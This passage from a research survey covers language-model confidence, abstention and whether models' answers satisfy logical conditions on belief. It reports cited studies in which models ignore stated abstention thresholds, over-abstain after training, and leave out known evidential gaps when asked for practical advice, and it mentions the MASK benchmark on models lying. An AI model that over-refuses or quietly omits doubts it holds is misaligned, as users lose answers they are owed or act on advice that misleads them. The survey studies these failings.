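Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models each predicted abstention even when the researchers controlled for the other. In Gemma, activations just before the answer predicted both kinds of confidence, including variation in each that the other did not explain. However, they were no better than token probabilities at predicting whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.62. The extra information in the activations was therefore about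 the model's own confidence, which in the terms of the earlier sections is closer to introspection about belief than about knowledge.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

The open rubric assumes that a model can apply a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose from 0 to 0.9, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining from every question. The result describes frontier models of late 2025, all of which now have successors.

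Moon tested whether models that abstain more at a higher threshold are actually following the rule, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). To follow the rule, a model has to treat abstaining as an available reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

The wording of the reply instruction affected abstention far more than the threshold did. With the rule alone at a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. After Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 *lowered* abstention, by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it.

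A logical check can detect the problem without knowledge of the model's beliefs. If those beliefs stay fixed and the model declines a question at one threshold, it must also decline it at every higher one. Without the extra line, the models broke this condition on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. Moon points out that the stated threshold might itself change a model's confidence, so these violations don't conclusively prove disobedience.

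Moon then removed the need for self-assessment with a prompt that showed the model its earlier answer, the probability that the answer was right and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about questions in the ordinary format changed by only about 3 percentage points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. These are small models, and the frontier models did respond to the threshold, but the results show that a high abstention rate alone is no evidence that a model is weighing its chance of being right.

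### Abstaining too much

The simplest abstention instruction tells a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested this on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. Without the instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. With it, the model answered 29% and got 22% of those wrong, but it also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B, given the instruction, answered 0.2% of the questions, too few to be useful.

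Their own method asks for a confidence figure, lists principles such as honesty and humility, and tells the model that it will score 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions, got 35.5% of those wrong and kept 81% of its right answers. Under the announced scoring, it averaged about 0.34 points per question, against 0.40 for abstaining every time and 0.45 under the plain instruction. If c is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when c − (1−c) > 0.4, or c > 0.7, and only 64.5% of the answers were right. Whether a model abstains too much therefore depends on the penalty for an error, and someone who mainly wants answers would still prefer the method that scored 0.34.

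Some questions have no answer because they leave out information or rest on a false premise. *AbstentionBench*, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models abstain on such questions across 20 datasets. Ravikumar reports that, on this benchmark, training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average across two pairs of models. He suggests that the models use the extra text to invent the missing context.

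Training a model to abstain can make it abstain too much. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, and it declined nearly all the questions that the original model got right with an estimated chance of being right above 0.75. Adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" brought it back to answering more than 90% of questions. Training with four thresholds made the model answer less as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 it still did no better than always abstaining. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B.

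Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared two ways to decide when a model should abstain. First, they trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, with a score that penalised mistakes, to choose between answering and abstaining, and found no consistent gain. Second, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy, the *selector*, on 8,000 of the original model's answers marked right or wrong, to decide which answers to let through. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the selector let through answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simple threshold on the original model's P(True), once calibrated, let through answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, so the comparison does not show what more training could achieve.

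A threshold outside the model can also come with a guarantee. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, collect a sample of questions with known answers and set the threshold so that a chosen share of the model's answers passes. Suppose half the model's answers in a large sample are right, and 40% of all answers and 64% of the right ones pass. Right answers that pass make up 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 of the sample, so 0.32/0.40, or 80%, of the answers that pass are right. With a correction for sample size, the same calculation gives a lower bound on accuracy for new questions. Across six datasets, the answers that passed were right 75% of the time on average.

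The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the sample. Similarly, the EPILOG system could infer from a failed search that a pig has no wings only because it was familiar with pigs. When the assumption fails, the relationship between low confidence and ignorance changes. The selector that Terven's group calibrated on TriviaQA scored worse on another question set, NQ-Open, than always abstaining would have. Moon calibrated a threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions and again scored worse than if they had answered none.

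## Logical closure and self-report in language models

Calibration and abstention tests score one answer at a time, whereas the conditions on a stable set concern how an agent's answers relate to one another. Each condition can be used to test a language model.

| Condition | Test | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ask a question and its negation | it says yes to both |
| Closure | Get the model to accept p and "if p, then q", then ask about q | it rejects q |
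| Positive introspection | Get the model to assert p, then ask whether it believes p | it says that it does not |
| Negative introspection | Find a question on which it has no settled answer, then ask whether it knows the answer | it says that it does |
| Completeness assumption | Ask about things it has no record of, on subjects it knows well and subjects it does not | it answers "no" on both |

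In the fourth test, the model must have no *settled* answer to the question. If a model gives the same wrong date for a battle every time and claims to know the date, it is wrong about the battle but right about what it believes, like Clara, who had the wrong time for her train. DeepSeek-V3 had no settled answer, since it gave three dates for the same birthday.

### What counts as a model's belief

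These tests assume that we can tell what a model believes, but its answers, stated confidence and token probabilities can disagree, as the previous section described. Researchers can get further evidence by training a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the model's activations. The probe in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts statements into true, false and neither, which match Bp, B¬p and ignorance whether p. The researchers then measure how much support a belief keeps when the model also takes into account another statement that it does not class as false. A belief's own probability only partly predicts this stability.

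Some philosophers think language models have no beliefs about the world for a closure test to measure. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that training consists entirely of predicting tokens, so any beliefs a model has are about statistical relations between tokens, not about things like Paris.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) collects evidence that a model trained to predict tokens can still represent what the tokens describe. A model trained on the board game Othello represents the board internally, and once a model has encoded a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, it uses that fact across prompts. Representing a board may not amount to having beliefs about it, though. MASK tests whether models lie, which requires knowing what they believe, so it checks whether their answers to related questions agree. Larger models pass these checks more often.

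Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask instead whether attributing a belief helps to predict what a model does. They asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three settings:

- whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease
- whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result

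For each case they used 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, and 13 asked for a decision that depended on it. They assumed that all 16 replies reflected a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of the replies and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much harder to predict. In the best models, asking for a probability once gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of replies. This supports attributing to a strong model a single degree of belief about a given question. It doesn't show that the model's beliefs about different questions fit together logically, as closure requires.

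A language model also doesn't have a single, fixed set of beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the replies depended on which passage came before. Moore's ideal agent learns nothing by thinking, because it already believes every consequence of its beliefs. A language model can reach different beliefs from the same facts, depending on the reasoning it happens to produce. The tests therefore make most sense within one conversation, although different conversations with the same model tend to produce similar beliefs.

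### Consistency and simple entailment

Researchers can test a model's consistency by asking it the same thing in different ways, without settling what belief is. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 families of questions, each a set of controlled rewordings. GPT-5.4 was consistent in 86.6% of families, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 60.3%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning left GPT-5.4's rate unchanged and raised GPT-5.4-mini's by 1.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 was least consistent on nested negation, at 50%, compared with 86% on propositional logic.

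Language models have long had difficulty with negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises several earlier studies. Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models could be less sensitive to negation than smaller ones unless they were trained to follow instructions. Elkins and Chun found in 2026 that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation.

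Moore's agent would believe everything if it believed both p and ¬p. A language model that answers yes to both a question and its negation does not go on to answer yes to every other question, so its two answers can't both come from one set of worlds W. They may come from two different sets, one for each prompt, or from something other than a set of worlds.

Closure is harder to test fairly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines it through *epistemic obligations*. Anyone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France must also accept that Paris is a city in France, and cannot then say that Paris is the capital of Portugal. These consequences are easy to infer, whereas logical omniscience would require accepting every logical consequence of one's beliefs.

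Even for close consequences, a model can break closure without making a mistake. Suppose it gives p a probability of 0.8 and "if p, then q" a probability of 0.8, and answers yes whenever a probability is above 0.75. It can consistently give q a probability below 0.75, so it would answer yes to both premises but not to q.

1. Each premise is false with probability 0.2, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.4.
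2. Both premises are therefore true with probability at least 0.6, and q is true whenever they both are.
3. So q must have a probability of at least 0.6, and a model that gives it exactly 0.6 is perfectly coherent.
4. That model says yes to both premises and does not say yes to q.

A fair test of logical closure should use premises the model is certain of, or check that its probability for the conclusion q is no lower than its probabilities for the premises allow.

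Smolin and Wilder's decision prompts test closure in this graded sense, because a degree of belief and a payoff together imply an action. Suppose a bet wins r points if an event with probability z happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. As with the penalties for wrong answers, the bet is worth taking only above a threshold, here z > 1/(r + 1). With r = 2 the threshold is 33.3%, so a model that gives the event a probability of 60% should take the bet. Smolin and Wilder also described this choice as an instruction to act above 33.3%, and as a rule that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

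The strongest model Smolin and Wilder examined closely, GPT-5.6 Terra, acted near the correct threshold under all three descriptions. Weaker models' thresholds shifted with the description, and these models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make this reluctance reasonable.

### Saying that one believes what one asserts

One way to answer "Do I believe p?" is to consider whether p is true. The philosopher Alex Byrne has defended "transparent" procedures of this kind, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?* A model that used one would satisfy positive introspection without inspecting its internal states, since whatever led it to assert p would also lead it to say that it believed p.

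The same shortcut gives wrong answers about other people. If a user says he believes that the Great Wall is visible from the moon, he does believe it, but a model that only considers whether the claim is true will answer that he doesn't. Using the KaBLE benchmark, which *Belief in the Machine* (2024) also describes, Suzgun and colleagues found that models often failed to acknowledge a user's stated belief when it was false. The shortcut would produce this pattern, though it may not be the cause. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) extends the test from "believe" to 18 verbs and compares instructions that require, permit or forbid checking the facts.

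G. E. Moore's sentence, "p, but I don't believe that p", gives a more direct test, because no consistent stable set can contain it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, told 12 models that a woman called Robin had sincerely said things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether this made sense. The models generally accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Their answers depended on context as well as wording. When told that Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, models with reasoning switched on accepted Moore's sentences 53 percentage points more often, and ordinary sentences only 6 points more often.

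Zheng and colleagues also asked each model in which of 12 situations Robin would say the sentence, and which situations she might be in, given that she had said it. The answers should match, but often didn't. Of the situations in which a model said Robin would not say the sentence, it still considered 27% to 58% possible with reasoning on, depending on the model family, and 2% to 34% without reasoning. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning texts, so they seem to have recalled a well-known puzzle and applied its solution. The tests all concern Robin's beliefs, so a model can pass them without reporting on its own.

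In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about themselves. Typically, a model had to say what the second character of its output would be if it completed a given sentence. Without training, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new kinds of task from 32.6% to 49.4%.

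Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of Llama 3.1 70B, and Llama still predicted its own behaviour better, by 17 percentage points. They concluded that Llama had access to facts about itself that GPT-4o could not learn from the examples. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting properties of a story the model would write.

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, however, so GPT-4o may be a poor stand-in for Llama. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared each model with close relatives, including copies that differed only in the random values training started from. For each of 21 open models, they measured which of two sentences the model gave a higher probability, then asked it which was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match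 them better than they match a close relative's.

A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of its closest relatives. Agreement between replies and probabilities was also low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although both gave mostly correct answers about grammar. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, had the same outcome. Unlike Binder and colleagues, Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, so the two results are compatible. Self-prediction seems to be something a model can learn, but there is no sign that it comes automatically with knowledge of language.

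### Detecting an internal state

The introspection axioms require only that an agent's reports about its beliefs match its beliefs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires accuracy and three further conditions. The report must depend causally on the state it describes, must not rely on the model reading its own earlier output, and must come from an internal representation *of* that state rather than directly express the state in words. Lindsey did not demonstrate the last condition directly.

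In his main method, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts", then added a pattern of activations for a known concept while the model ran. When he injected the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1, which later Claude models have succeeded, detected and named the injected concepts about 20% of the time under the best settings. In another experiment, he put the word "bread" into a model's reply, and the model said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Lindsey says that failures of introspection remain the norm.

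Singh and colleagues think such results show less than they seem to. In Lindsey's design, something is unusual in every trial with an injection, so a model could succeed by noticing that something is odd. They added trials with no injection but a strange prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had detected injections at above-chance rates, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the models could choose prompt tampering as a separate answer, they couldn't distinguish it from an injection. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

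Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on belief by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France but the prompt presents evidence for Rome. Steinmetz Yalon's group measured how strongly the model represented each answer internally, sorted the measurements into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time for the learned answer and 42% for the one in the prompt. Singh and colleagues then trained a probe whose only input was two of the names involved, without any context, and it scored 57% and 50%. The model's success is therefore not evidence that it was consulting its own beliefs.

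This objection matters less for autoepistemic reasoning than for claims about machine self-awareness. The older-brother argument depends on ¬Bp being true, so a model that inferred ¬Bp from the wording of the question could still use the argument, provided its inferences were right often enough.

### Admitting ignorance

The abstention experiments in the previous section are the main evidence on negative introspection, and they require models that sometimes abstain. Kumaran's group gave its cautious instructions to a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

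A model's admissions of ignorance also depend on what the user asks for. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) used six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI, each with a correlation but too little evidence to establish a cause. One version of the prompt asked for academic scrutiny and the other for practical advice. Two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), one GPT model (5.5) and one Gemini model (3.1 Pro) each gave 60 responses to each version. They pointed out the missing evidence in 91.7% to 100% of the academic responses and in 6.7% to 18.3% of the practical ones. When the practical prompt asked for concrete recommendations or a rationale, only one response in 200 pointed it out.

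Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships", and 71.4% to 100% of them expressed the caution they had left out. The follow-up hinted at what was missing, so the recovery rate probably makes the models look better than they are, but it still suggests that they could have recognised the gap. In Moore's logic, whether ¬Bp holds depends only on W, not on who is asking or why. Okumura makes no claim about internal states, and an adviser who leaves out a doubt may still have it, but for the user who acts on the advice, the effect is the same as if the adviser had no doubt.

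The completeness test has less direct evidence behind it. To pass, a model should say that no US president has been called Kowalski, because it would know of one, and should decline to say whether a small town has had a mayor of that name. It recalls no such person in either case, so it has to judge how fully its training text covers presidents and mayors, without a list of what that text contained. Following a default rule such as "A if B unless C" is easier, because the rule supplies the completeness assumption.

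### Adding a solver

Several systems give the language model a partner that satisfies the formal conditions by construction. Many use *answer set programming*, the modern form of the logic programs that Gelfond and Lifschitz studied. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) gives their definition of an *answer set*, which tests a proposed set of facts S:

1. Delete every rule that contains "not p" for some p in S.
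2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules.
3. S is an answer set if it is a smallest set that satisfies the rules that are left.

In the earlier shop program, it is a weekday, and the shop is open on weekdays that are not holidays. Let S contain "weekday" and "open". "Holiday" is not in S, so the rule becomes "open if weekday". S is the smallest set that satisfies the fact and this rule, so it is an answer set. If the only rule is "p if p", {p} is not an answer set, because the empty set already satisfies the rule. An answer set therefore cannot contain a belief whose only support is itself.

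In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a language model translates a problem from English into an answer set program, a solver runs it, and the model revises the program using the solver's feedback. The system, LLM+ASP, achieved an average relative improvement of 52% over language models working alone, with a particular advantage on problems with defaults and exceptions. *NeSyC* (2025) applies answer set programming to agents that act in physical environments, where actions keep changing the facts.

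| Condition | What the solver ensures | What still depends on the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No accepted answer set contains a fact and its strong negation | Whether its replies agree with the answer set |
| Closure | Every rule that applies has its conclusion in the set | Whether it wrote down the right rules |
| Negative introspection | "Not p" holds exactly when p is absent from the set | Whether it recorded what it had learned |
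| Completeness assumption | "Not p" counts as false only what the rules say to treat that way | Whether the record is complete on that subject |

The last row matters most for an agent in an open environment. A robot with no record of a cup on the table may not have looked, so, like the pharmacy program, it needs a rule that allows for that possibility.

How much the pairing guarantees depends on what the neural part does. The system in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) handles syllogisms such as "all terriers are dogs, all dogs are animals, so all terriers are animals". Neural networks suggest which premises to use, and a symbolic prover constructs the proof. If the suggested premises are not enough, the prover starts again with all the available premises, so bad suggestions can slow the system down but never produce a wrong answer. In LLM+ASP, the language model writes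 the premises, so a mistranslation can lead to a valid proof of something false.

*Neural Decision-Propagation for Answer Set Programming* (2026) identifies the step between the network and the solver as a general weakness, because the network's graded output must be converted into symbols before the solver can use it. The paper proposes a solver that works with continuous values throughout. This would make the two easier to connect, but it wouldn't show that the symbols match the answers the network would give if a user asked it directly.

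### A standard, or another kind of self-knowledge

Those who treat the formal conditions as a standard can argue from what listeners infer. A user who hears that a bridge is closed will conclude that she can't drive over it, whether a person or a program told her. On this view, an agent that denies the consequences of its own assertions is incoherent, however it stores its beliefs, and the models described here don't meet the standard.

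The other side points out that people would fail the same tests. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) presents the introspection axioms as idealisations, with negative introspection the most debatable. Smolin and Wilder note that people convert their beliefs into numbers and actions imperfectly, and that how a question is asked affects the answer. Few people conclude from this that humans have no beliefs. If a model's reports about itself come in degrees and vary with context, it makes more sense to ask how reliable they are than whether they always satisfy an axiom.

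Reliability is a better measure of introspection than of consistency. The probabilities of p and ¬p must add up to 1, so a model that is nearly certain of both is wrong whether we treat belief as all-or-nothing or as a matter of degree. Imperfect self-knowledge can still be useful, and a graded version of the older-brother argument shows how useful it is.

Suppose a model considers 200 statements, half of them true. It recognises 95 of the true ones and never accepts a false one. If it answers "no" to everything it doesn't recognise, it rejects 5 true statements and 100 false ones, so about 95% of its "no" answers are right. If it recognises only 30 of the true ones, it answers "no" 170 times and is right about 59% of the time. The recognition rate thus replaces the premise "if it were true, I would know", but it holds only for a particular subject and setting. Okumura's models pointed out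 missing evidence far less often when the prompt asked for advice, so a rate measured on exam questions is a poor guide to what the same model will admit when giving advice.
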